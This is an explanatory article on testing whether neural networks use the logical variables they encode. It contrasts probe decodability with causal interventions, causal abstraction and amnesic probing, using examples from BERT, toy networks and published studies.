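# How to test whether a neural network uses the logical variables it encodes

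## What does it mean to say that a network uses a logical variable?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. An automatic training procedure sets the constants in that arithmetic, adjusting them example by example until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Trained networks can answer questions of logic, such as whether one sentence follows from another, but people can't tell how just by reading the constants. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside these networks. Some of this research concerns logical variables, which are quantities a logical procedure would work out on the way to its answer, such as whether a statement is true or which of two words is more general. Researchers can often recover the value of such a variable from the numbers inside a network, but finding out whether the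 network's answer depends on that value takes a different kind of experiment.

### Internal states and training

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a position, and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at every position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Within a layer, an attention component mostly moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward component transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum:

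vector after layer *k* = vector after layer *k* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

Because each layer adds to the vector, information from an early layer can persist to the end. The vector at one layer and one position, for a given input, is called an internal state, or activation. The standard small version of BERT, a 2018 language model often used in these experiments, computes 12 such vectors for every token, so a pair of sentences totalling 20 tokens yields 240 internal states. An experimenter can pause the computation at any of them, read the numbers, overwrite them and let the remaining layers run.

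Training usually has two stages, which Harding illustrates with BERT in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In pretraining, BERT learned from a large body of general text to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one sentence came after another. In fine-tuning, researchers attach a small classifier to the last layer and train it and the network together on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. GPT-3, a model from 2020, can attempt many tasks without fine-tuning. The user poses the question as ordinary text, and the weights (the constants set by training) don't change.

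### Correlation, intervention and causal models

Two quantities correlate when knowing one helps in guessing the other. An intervention sets one of them from outside, and the experimenter sees whether the other changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the difference with a gas grill:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
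- meat cooked = flame × meat on

This is a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for each that computes its value from the values of other variables. A few variables, such as the knob, are set from outside the model. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the gas level and the flame are both 3, and the meat comes out well done, which is also 3. To intervene on the flame, we replace its rule with "flame = 1" and leave the other rules unchanged. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because its rule doesn't depend on the flame. Someone who only watched the grill with the igniter pressed would see the gas level and the flame rise and fall together, and could not tell from that which one caused the other to change.

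Suppose the grill also has a gauge that shows the gas level. The needle's position predicts very well how the meat will turn out, but bending the needle doesn't affect the meat. Similarly, an internal state of a network can predict the network's output without affecting it.

A network is a structural causal model whose variables are its internal states and whose rules are its arithmetic. A short logical program is also a structural causal model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build on this shared form in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. An experimenter can override a rule in the program, make what should be the corresponding change in the network, and compare the outcomes. They also note that anyone with a network's weights can record and alter any of its internal states, within the limits of computing power, whereas brain scientists have no such access to the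 brain.

### A rule with four cases

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduces a logical task small enough to write out in full. It is a special case of natural language inference (NLI), in which a network decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In this task, the two sentences differ in a single word, and one word is more general than the other. "Dance" entails "move", since whoever dances moves. Negation reverses the entailment, so "not move" entails "not dance", but someone who does not dance may or may not move.

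A three-step program solves the task. It works out the relation between the two words and stores it in a variable called *lexrel*. If "not" is present, it returns the reverse of *lexrel*. Otherwise it returns *lexrel* unchanged. The program only needs to check whether "not" is present because, in these examples, "not" governs the replaced word.

| Premise | Hypothesis | *lexrel* | "not"? | Correct answer |
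|---|---|---|---|---|
| The children are holding flowers | The children are holding plants | specific to general | no | entailment |
| The children are holding plants | The children are holding flowers | general to specific | no | neutral |
| The children are not holding flowers | The children are not holding plants | specific to general | yes | neutral |
| The children are not holding plants | The children are not holding flowers | general to specific | yes | entailment |

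Let L, the value of *lexrel*, be 1 if the premise has the more specific word and 0 if it has the more general one. Let N be 1 if "not" governs the word and 0 if it does not. The premise entails the hypothesis exactly when L and N differ. Flipping *lexrel* while leaving "not" alone therefore always flips the correct answer, so an experimenter who changes the variable knows in advance what should happen. But *lexrel* alone does not determine the answer, because each of its values goes with "entailment" in one case and "neutral" in the other. A classifier that recovers *lexrel* has therefore not recovered the answer itself.

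The general property behind the reversal is monotonicity. A context is upward monotone if replacing a specific word with a more general one keeps the sentence true, as in "she is holding flowers". It is downward monotone if replacing a general word with a more specific one does. "Not" creates a downward monotone context, and so does "all" for the noun after it, since "all cats are beautiful" entails "all white cats are beautiful" but not the reverse. Monotonicity has been a standard category in diagnostic tests of language understanding for decades, according to the *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025).

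### Three claims of rising strength

**The network encodes the variable.** This means that the internal states at some location differ systematically with the value of *lexrel*. Harding argues that a single vector carries no information on its own, just as a single message carries none without a code. The information lies in the pattern of states over a whole set of inputs. The amount of information is the uncertainty about the variable before the state is known minus the uncertainty that remains afterward, or I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where Z is the variable and h is the state. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict *lexrel* from the states while the network stays fixed. If no probe does better on new examples than chance and suitable controls, that counts against the claim.

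However, it counts only against encoding in a form that such a probe can read. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the retina as an example. The retina's signals contain the information needed to identify an object, but a simple linear classifier cannot extract it, and the later stages of vision exist partly to put it into a readable form. Similarly, the two words in a text determine *lexrel*, so in the loosest sense the input already encodes it, and so does every layer that preserves the words. A powerful enough probe can also find the variable even if the network does not compute it. If a state holds the network's correct answer and a record of "not", the probe can work out *lexrel* from those two. Saying that a network encodes a variable is therefore a substantial claim only when the researcher limits what the probe may do.

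The claim that the network uses the variable is causal. It means that changing only the encoded value of *lexrel* changes the output as the rule requires. For "holding flowers, so holding plants", reversing *lexrel* should move the output from entailment to neutral, and for the same pair under "not", from neutral to entailment. Harding proposes a somewhat weaker condition, that performance on the task should suffer when an intervention reduces the information about the variable and leaves the state otherwise unchanged. Such a drop in performance shows that something depended on the information, but not that the dependence follows the rule.

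Two kinds of result would refute the claim for a given location. First, the output may stay the same when the state is changed. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can hold relevant information in a readable format and still have no causal effect. Second, the output may change in the wrong way. If changing the state pushed the answer towards "neutral" whether or not "not" was present, the state would be directly favouring an answer, and the label *lexrel* would be a mistake. Neither result rules out that the network uses the variable elsewhere, since its value may be held in another location or in several at once. The "and nothing else" requirement is also harder to meet than it looks, because one vector carries information about many properties, and an imprecise change to one of them disturbs others.

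**The network as a whole computes by the rule.** The strongest claim is that every variable in the program has a counterpart in the network, and that intervening on a variable and on its counterpart has matching effects across all the inputs in question. This relation is called causal abstraction. A network could use *lexrel* at one location and still not follow the program, for example if it used the variable for common words but memorised answers for rare ones.

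Two programs can give the same output on every input but use different intermediate variables. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that outputs x + y + z as its introductory example. One program for this adds x and y first and then z, while another adds y and z first and then x. Replacing the intermediate sum in a run on (1, 2, 3) with the one from a run on (4, 5, 9) makes their totals differ: the first program returns (4 + 5) + 3 = 12, and the second returns 1 + (5 + 9) = 15. The paper's own illustration uses (4, 5, 6) as the source input, which gives 12 under both programs, so that replacement does not distinguish them.

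On a strict reading, one mismatch between program and network is enough to refute the claim. Few real networks would meet this standard, because they make errors. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that departs from a simple program on a single pair of inputs. Strictly, the network implements a more complicated program that includes the exception. But the simple program may still be the better explanation, because it lets us call the odd output an error and may predict more elsewhere. How many mismatches to allow is therefore a matter of judgement, so researchers have good reason to state their tolerance beforehand.

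### Why a correct answer settles none of them

Current models answer many logic problems correctly. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six of 14 language models judged the validity of syllogisms with more than 95% accuracy. These scores measure only outputs, and Barez and colleagues write that two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations.

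A network could match the four-case rule on every pair from its training without computing *lexrel*, by storing two labels for each pair of words, one for when "not" is present and one for when it is absent. Geiger and colleagues, who raise this possibility in the 2020 paper, guarded against it by testing on words that had not occurred in the negated training examples, a test that a pure lookup table fails. But they regard passing as weak evidence, because success on new examples has no formal link to any particular internal structure. There may be more sophisticated shortcuts that the test does not rule out.

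Wrong answers are also ambiguous. Before any training on negated examples of this kind, a BERT model fine-tuned on a general NLI dataset scored 94.4% on the examples without "not" and 2.2% on those with it. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the second score suggests that the network ignored "not". We would expect this result from a network that computes *lexrel* and uses it but leaves out the reversal, and also from a lookup table with no column for "not".

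### Teaching logic and finding it

After further fine-tuning on negated examples, the same model scored 90.0% on negated sentences with new words. It had little chance to learn the reversal earlier, because only 38 examples in the general dataset had negation in both sentences. A BERT that was pretrained but skipped the general NLI data scored 96.7%, and one with no pretraining scored 62.3%. These results suggest that the model learned the relations between words in pretraining and the reversal in fine-tuning.

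Researchers who fine-tune a network on a rule want a certain behaviour, and they can test for it with new examples. Answers are a poor guide to whether pretraining had already produced logical structure, before any training on the rule. A pretrained model may answer correctly from associations between words that often occur together. It may also hold *lexrel* in its states and answer wrongly, because nothing downstream applies the reversal or because the format of the question is unfamiliar. Fine-tuning the model until its answers are consistently correct alters the states in dispute. Researchers therefore have to find the variable in the pretrained network's own states, change it, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

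Even good internal evidence from a fine-tuned network does not fill this gap. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a harder logical task, with quantifiers such as "every" and "some", and it reached 88% accuracy. They also trained it to predict the relation between each pair of matching phrases, and these relations were the intermediate variables they later looked for inside it. Finding them there is evidence of what such training can teach a network, but much weaker evidence about what BERT contained before.

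## Why is it not enough that a probe can read the variable?

Researchers who want to find *lexrel* inside a network usually start with a probe, because probes take little compute to train and work on any network whose internal states can be inspected. But a high probe score doesn't show that the network computed the variable, or that any later layer responds to it. Networks of two or three units are enough to illustrate both gaps.

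### Training and scoring a probe

The researcher freezes the network, runs it on a few thousand labelled sentence pairs, and saves the internal state at one layer and position for each pair. In the small version of BERT, this state is a vector of 768 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

The probe predicts *lexrel* = 1 if the score is positive and *lexrel* = 0 otherwise. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of internal states, and the score measures how far a state lies along it. For a variable with more than two values, the probe computes a score for each value and predicts the one with the highest score. Non-linear probes are usually multilayer perceptrons (MLPs),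 small networks with their own hidden layers between the state and the prediction.

The researcher then tests the probe on examples held back from its training. Two common measures are accuracy and AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Neither measure means much without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether an accuracy of 87.8% would be high or low, and lists the baselines researchers use: always guessing the most common label, a probe on simpler word vectors, or a probe on a randomised version of the same network. Probes on randomised networks do surprisingly well, because random arithmetic still preserves a lot of the input. The score also depends on the probe and its training examples, not only on the network.

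### What the probe computes for itself

Suppose a network has two inputs, p and q, each either 0 or 1. Its hidden layer has two units, P and Q, which copy the inputs, and its output is p. Nothing in this network combines p with q.

| p | q | P + Q | p and q | exactly one of p, q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe with the score P + Q − 1.5 reads "p and q" with 100% accuracy, because the score is positive only in the last row. But the network never computed "p and q", since the probe does both the addition and the thresholding.

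Here a linear probe cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of p and q is true. For any choice of weights, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). To compute XOR, the probe would have to make one pair of scores negative and the other positive, but then the sums couldn't be equal. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, the score P + Q − 0.5 is wrong only for (1, 1).

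An MLP probe gets all four rows of the table right. Let g be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Then g(P + Q) − 2g(P + Q − 1) equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 down the rows, which is XOR. The probe has computed XOR itself from copies of P and Q.

The correct answer in the negation task is also an XOR, since the premise entails the hypothesis exactly when L and N differ. Suppose a network held L and N in separate units and had not yet combined them. An MLP probe would predict the answer perfectly, and a researcher might conclude that the network had already applied the reversal at that layer. A linear probe would get at most three of the four cases right. The main argument for linear probes is that they do less of the computation themselves.

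In larger networks, even XOR can become linearly readable without anyone having trained for it. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute "and" for every pair of its 100 inputs. Each hidden unit ended up giving each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no discernible pattern. So for any two inputs, some units weight both positively, some weight both negatively, and some weight one positively and the other negatively. Newgas shows that weighted sums of these units can give "and" or any other function of the two inputs, so a linear probe could read XOR from this network even though it learned only "and". For example, with a constant of 0.05 added to each unit, we can get XOR by adding the values of two units, one that weights only the first input positively and one that weights only the second positively, and subtracting twice the value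 of a unit that weights both negatively. The result is 0.15 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, apart from noise from the other inputs.

Something similar may happen in language models. In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggests that a model computes feature A slightly differently depending on whether feature B is present, and that a probe can pick up the difference. Another points out that computing only "or" gives about 75% accuracy on XOR, so scores up to that level are not evidence of XOR. One commenter put the name Alice or Bob before product reviews and probed for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. The probes scored above 90% on each feature separately but no more than 75% on the XOR.

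### A unit that nothing downstream reads

Now add a unit R to the small network, with the value g(P + Q − 1). R is 1 when p and q are both 1, and 0 otherwise, so this time the network really does compute "p and q". But give R an outgoing weight of zero:

output = P + 0 × R

A probe on R reads "p and q" perfectly, but overwriting R with the opposite value doesn't change the output on any input, so R has no causal effect on the output. Checking that R agrees with the output wouldn't show that the network uses R either. If the network's task were to answer "p and q" and it computed the answer directly from P and Q, R would match the output in all four cases without influencing it.

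Geiger and colleagues (2021) describe a network that adds three numbers and encodes x + y without using it. Its three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and their outgoing weights are 0, 1 and 0. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read x + y from the first unit without error, but changing that unit's value from 3 to 9 leaves the output at 6.

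Researchers train a probe on pairs of a state and a label, without using the weights that lead from that state to the output. If we change R's outgoing weight from 0 to 5, the network behaves differently, but the probe, its data and its score stay the same. We therefore can't distinguish the two networks by any score computed from those data.

In a trained network, a direction in the state rarely has exactly zero effect on later layers. But a state with hundreds of dimensions can have directions that barely affect those layers, and a probe trained to maximise accuracy may well use one of them.

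### Random labels

Researchers have proposed several controls to make probe scores more informative. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed probes that memorise. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 labels such as "singular noun". For comparison, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can solve it only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

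| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate, but the large MLP could have scored nearly as high on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

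Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to this remedy because the control task is unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label. They also argue that a researcher who wants to know how much information a state holds should use the most powerful probe available. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since a powerful probe gives a better estimate of the information present and a weak one is a better guide to what is easy to extract. Belinkov adds that giving each word a random label suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply this method to properties of whole sentences.

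Researchers have since used the method to control for other confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states, taken from a model's written-out reasoning, will recover the answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers score higher than this control, so they must be reading more than position. On average, their AUROC exceeds the control's by about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B.

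### Information the task does not need

A selective probe may still find information that plays no part in the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset. From its 392,702 training pairs, they selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. A network trained on this subset gains nothing by tracking tense, because tense never varies. They trained comparison networks on ordinary MultiNLI samples of equal size, then probed all the networks for tense on separate sentences, and repeated the procedure for whether the subject and the object are singular or plural. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for one of their networks, a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a sentence word by word in both directions:

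| Word vectors at the start | Probed property in training | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | varies | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Pretrained | constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Random | varies | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Random | constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

The probes could read the property almost equally well whether or not it could help the network with its task. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, and some remained without them. The probes were MLPs with 200 hidden units, which is large by Hewitt and Liang's standard. But each comparison used the same kind of probe on both sides, and the target words in the probe's test sentences did not occur in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

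Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which one string of letters "entails" another if both begin with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes still detected the c well above chance, but less accurately when the network's states were smaller, which suggests that spare capacity makes a network more likely to encode information the task doesn't require.

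Similarly, a probe that finds *lexrel* in a fine-tuned BERT may be detecting information the model already encoded after pretraining, whether or not the fine-tuned network uses it.

The random-label control checks whether the probe learned the labels itself instead of reading them from the network's states, and the constant-property control shows that a network can encode information that its task doesn't require. Neither control involves changing a state and then running the rest of the network. A probe on the inert unit R would do well on selectivity, because R takes only two values and leaves the probe little room to memorise anything. Geiger and colleagues also found that selectivity made no qualitative difference in their quantifier experiment, where probes succeeded at nearly every location and swaps at only a few.

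### Brackets: readable but removable

Several recent experiments use both a probe and an intervention on the same network. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]), a task whose variables are known. The brackets were drawn from 20 or more types. To predict a closing bracket, a network needs the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still open, known as the top of the stack. Two other variables describe the nesting: depth, the number of brackets currently open, and distance, how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms. The networks were at least 98% accurate on pairs of brackets ten or more positions apart.

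All three variables were decodable, although not equally. A probe read the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. For depth, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 in the main network, and for distance it was only 0.35. The researchers then subtracted from each state its component along the directions that the probes used. For depth, this cost no accuracy at all in networks trained on harder versions of the task. For distance, they compared the damage with that from removing equally many random directions, out of 64:

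| Directions removed | Loss of accuracy, distance directions | Loss of accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |

Removing random directions did much more harm than removing the ones that carry the decoded variable. By contrast, blocking a closing bracket's attention to the top of the stack in the harder versions lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position.

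The network may still use depth and distance. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors from which the network computes where to attend. The share of attention on the top of the stack, which had been close to 1, fell by 0.78 to 0.89. So the directions that seemed unused in one place took part in the computation in another. This is probably because the probes read the state after the last layer, when the attention computation is already complete. The top of the stack shows the same pattern. The network clearly depends on it, and a probe can decode it perfectly from the final state, but removing it there did much less damage than blocking attention. A variable can therefore be decodable at a location where the network no longer needs it.

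### Counting: influence without a readable count

A probe can also miss a location that matters. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in an image, with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector for each, plus one summary vector from which it reads the answer. They ran the network on an image with two shapes and on the same image with one shape deleted. They then copied the vector for the remaining shape's patch from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, even though the patch contains the same shape in both images.

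Linear probes recovered the count poorly from shape patches in these middle layers. They recovered it with more than 90% accuracy in the final layers, where copying the patches no longer changed the answer. Probes recovered the count from the summary vector with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that vector changed the answer only in the final layers.

In an account they call preliminary, Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the patches to the summary vector, and that this transfer is over by the final layers. The mismatch in the middle layers could also arise because the probes had to name the exact count from one to ten, whereas the swaps only had to shift the answer from one number towards another. A rough or non-linear encoding of the count could be enough for that. Either way, a poor probe score at one location does not prove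 that the location is irrelevant.

### Readable early, rarely a lever

The evidence from language models is less clear. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies a relation close to *lexrel*, namely which broader concept a given concept falls under. Linear methods recovered it in all four models tested, with accuracy between roughly 0.5 and 0.9. The paper also measures how well editing the same directions controlled the model's word predictions. Two Llama models did relatively well on both measures, but Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy but little control. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full state of Chameleon-7B performed at its ceiling in every layer, while the causal effect was concentrated in one layer.

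In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked the two properties across eight training snapshots of each of six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. In every size, probes read the target variable of four simple tasks with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 of 143,000 onward. The models' own answers lagged far behind. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUROC of the answers started at 0.52, barely better than guessing, and reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

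Xun then pushed the internal states along the probe's direction and measured how far the correct answer gained on its competitors, compared with pushes of equal length in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and snapshot, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48. In four of the five exceptions, all in the first 2,000 steps, the push made the correct answer less likely. The one positive exception was gone by the next snapshot. The paper's subtitle describes representations that become readable before they become causal, but in these results they mostly never become causal.

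It is debatable how much this shows about whether the models use the variable. The pushes had length 1, which isn't small compared with the typical component of the largest model's states along the probe's direction, 2.16 at the end of training. Stronger pushes didn't help either. But in the two largest models the measurement noise, about 0.03, was greater than the biggest effect found anywhere in the study, 0.016, so small real effects could have gone unnoticed. A partial repetition on another model family, OLMo 2, gave weaker evidence of the same result. More importantly, the best direction for reading a variable need not be the one that later layers respond to. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also reports this gap for probes of truth. Xun's result is good evidence that pushing along a probe's direction is a poor way to influence a model, but much weaker evidence that the models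 don't use the variable.

### What probes are good for

Some uses of probes don't require the network to use the variable. Someone who wants a warning when a certain kind of content appears in a model's states needs only a reliable reading, and according to Xun's results, probes can give one from very early in training. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar point about states that researchers reuse as input to another system, where the information in the states matters but how it got there doesn't.

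Probes mainly supply hypotheses about which variables a network uses and where. A network has far too many combinations of layer, position and direction to intervene on all of them, but probes can help researchers choose where to begin, and sometimes they point to the right place. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to read from a language model whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then used the probes to adjust the model's states. The model got better at choosing matching verbs on examples designed to test agreement. In Chameleon-7B, a probe restricted to a single direction was informative only in roughly the first 16 layers. Those layers included the one with the strongest causal effect, but the probe didn't single it out.

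Probes also help to interpret an intervention that has worked. If copying a state changes the answer, the state matters, but the change doesn't show what the state carries. The middle-layer states that Huang and Chang copied could have held the full count, a rough count or some intermediate signal. The weak probe scores were evidence against an exact count, as were the results of further swaps. When they copied the state of one shape from a four-shape image into an image with only that shape, the answer rose from one to two, and copying a second or third shape along with it never raised the answer to four.

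## What does deleting the variable show?

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposes deleting from the network's internal state whatever probes can read about a variable, running the rest of the network on what is left, and measuring how much worse it does at its own task. A large drop in performance is evidence that the network needed the information, but little evidence of how the network used it.

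### The procedure

For *lexrel* in the negation task, the experiment would run as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict *lexrel* from the states at one location. If it does no better than always guessing the most common label, stop, because the method has nothing to remove.
2. Remove from every state the directions that such probes use, and train a fresh probe to check that it now fails.
3. Put the altered states back and run the remaining layers.
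4. Compare the network's accuracy with its accuracy before the removal, and with its accuracy after control interventions that don't target *lexrel*.

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, and the controls barely lower it. We could then conclude that the network depended on something in the removed directions. But the logical rule gives an answer only when *lexrel* is 0 or 1, so it doesn't predict the network's answer to any single input after the deletion. The drop would fit a network that combines *lexrel* with "not" as the rule requires, but it could also occur in a lookup table if the removed directions helped to tell the word pairs apart.

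The result is harder to interpret when deleting the variable doesn't hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues argued that if removing a variable barely hurts performance, the variable is not a significant factor in how the network does the task. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. For example, if two positions each hold p and the output is the larger of the two values, deleting p at just one position changes nothing, even though the output depends entirely on p.

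### Projecting out a direction

The removal method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it to strip unwanted information, such as gender, from the vectors that represent words. Each step removes one direction. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the step multiplies the state h by the matrix

P = I − wwᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying this out gives Ph = h − (w·h)w, so the step measures how far the state lies along w and subtracts exactly that much.

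If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the probe's reading is w·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2w = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the reading is then 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Every other state's reading also becomes zero when w times that reading is subtracted from the state, so the probe now gives all inputs the same prediction. No smaller change to h would have brought its reading to zero.

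One projection is rarely enough, because a state can encode the variable along several directions. Suppose the state (2, 1) came from an input with *lexrel* = 1 and the state (−1, 0.5) from an input with *lexrel* = 0. The first projection turns the second state into (−0.88, 0.66). The old probe can no longer separate the two states, but a new probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) scores them 1 and −1.1. A second projection removes that direction too, and both states become (0, 0).

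INLP therefore trains a new probe on the projected states, projects out its direction, and repeats. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so later rounds don't restore what earlier rounds removed. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. For a variable with many labels, the probe has one weight vector per label, and each round can remove that many directions. In the two-dimensional example, two rounds left nothing. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so more of them remain, but removing a direction also removes any other information the state held there.

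INLP also removes only what a linear probe can detect. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance, but a small MLP still reached 85.0%. This limitation matters less at BERT's last layer, where Elazar and colleagues ran their main experiments. They point out in the slides for a 2021 talk that the network only multiplies that layer's state by a matrix to score the possible words, so no later layers can rebuild the variable from the non-linear information that remains.

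### Random directions and restored labels

Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions, as in the bracket experiments, because any large change to a state may harm the network. If removing random directions does as much damage as removing the targeted ones, the experiment gives no evidence that the network needs the variable.

The other control tests whether INLP also removed information correlated with the label. For example, a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so probes for the role may use directions that carry position. The researchers restored the true label by attaching a vector of 32 numbers that identified it to each altered state. They then retrained the word-prediction matrix and left the rest of the network frozen. If accuracy returns to its old level, the missing label is enough to explain the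 damage; otherwise, INLP must have removed something else that mattered.

Recovery is limited evidence because retraining also lets the network make up for other losses, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Even with intact states, attaching the labels and retraining raised accuracy three to four points above the original 94%, so a full recovery should reach about 97% or 98%.

### What BERT needed to predict a word

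These experiments tested BERT on its pretraining task, naming the word at a given position. In the main version, the word was visible in the input, so accuracy started at 94%. Elazar and colleagues removed six properties in turn. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. Part-of-speech tags came in a fine version, such as "singular noun", and a coarse one, such as "noun". Entity labels mark the names of people, organisations and so on, and the last two properties mark where a phrase starts or ends.

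| Property (number of labels) | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (41) | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
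| Entity label (19) | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start (2) | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end (2) | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The clearest result is for coarse part of speech. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by less than five, and restoring the labels brought accuracy fully back. Probes identified phrase boundaries with about 85% accuracy, far better than guessing, yet removing them did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

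*Amnesic Probing* also concludes that dependency labels are important for word prediction, but the evidence for this is weak. INLP removed 738 of the state's 768 directions, and the remaining 30 are too few to support much prediction. Removing random directions hurt prediction nearly as much, and restoring the labels recovered only part of the loss.

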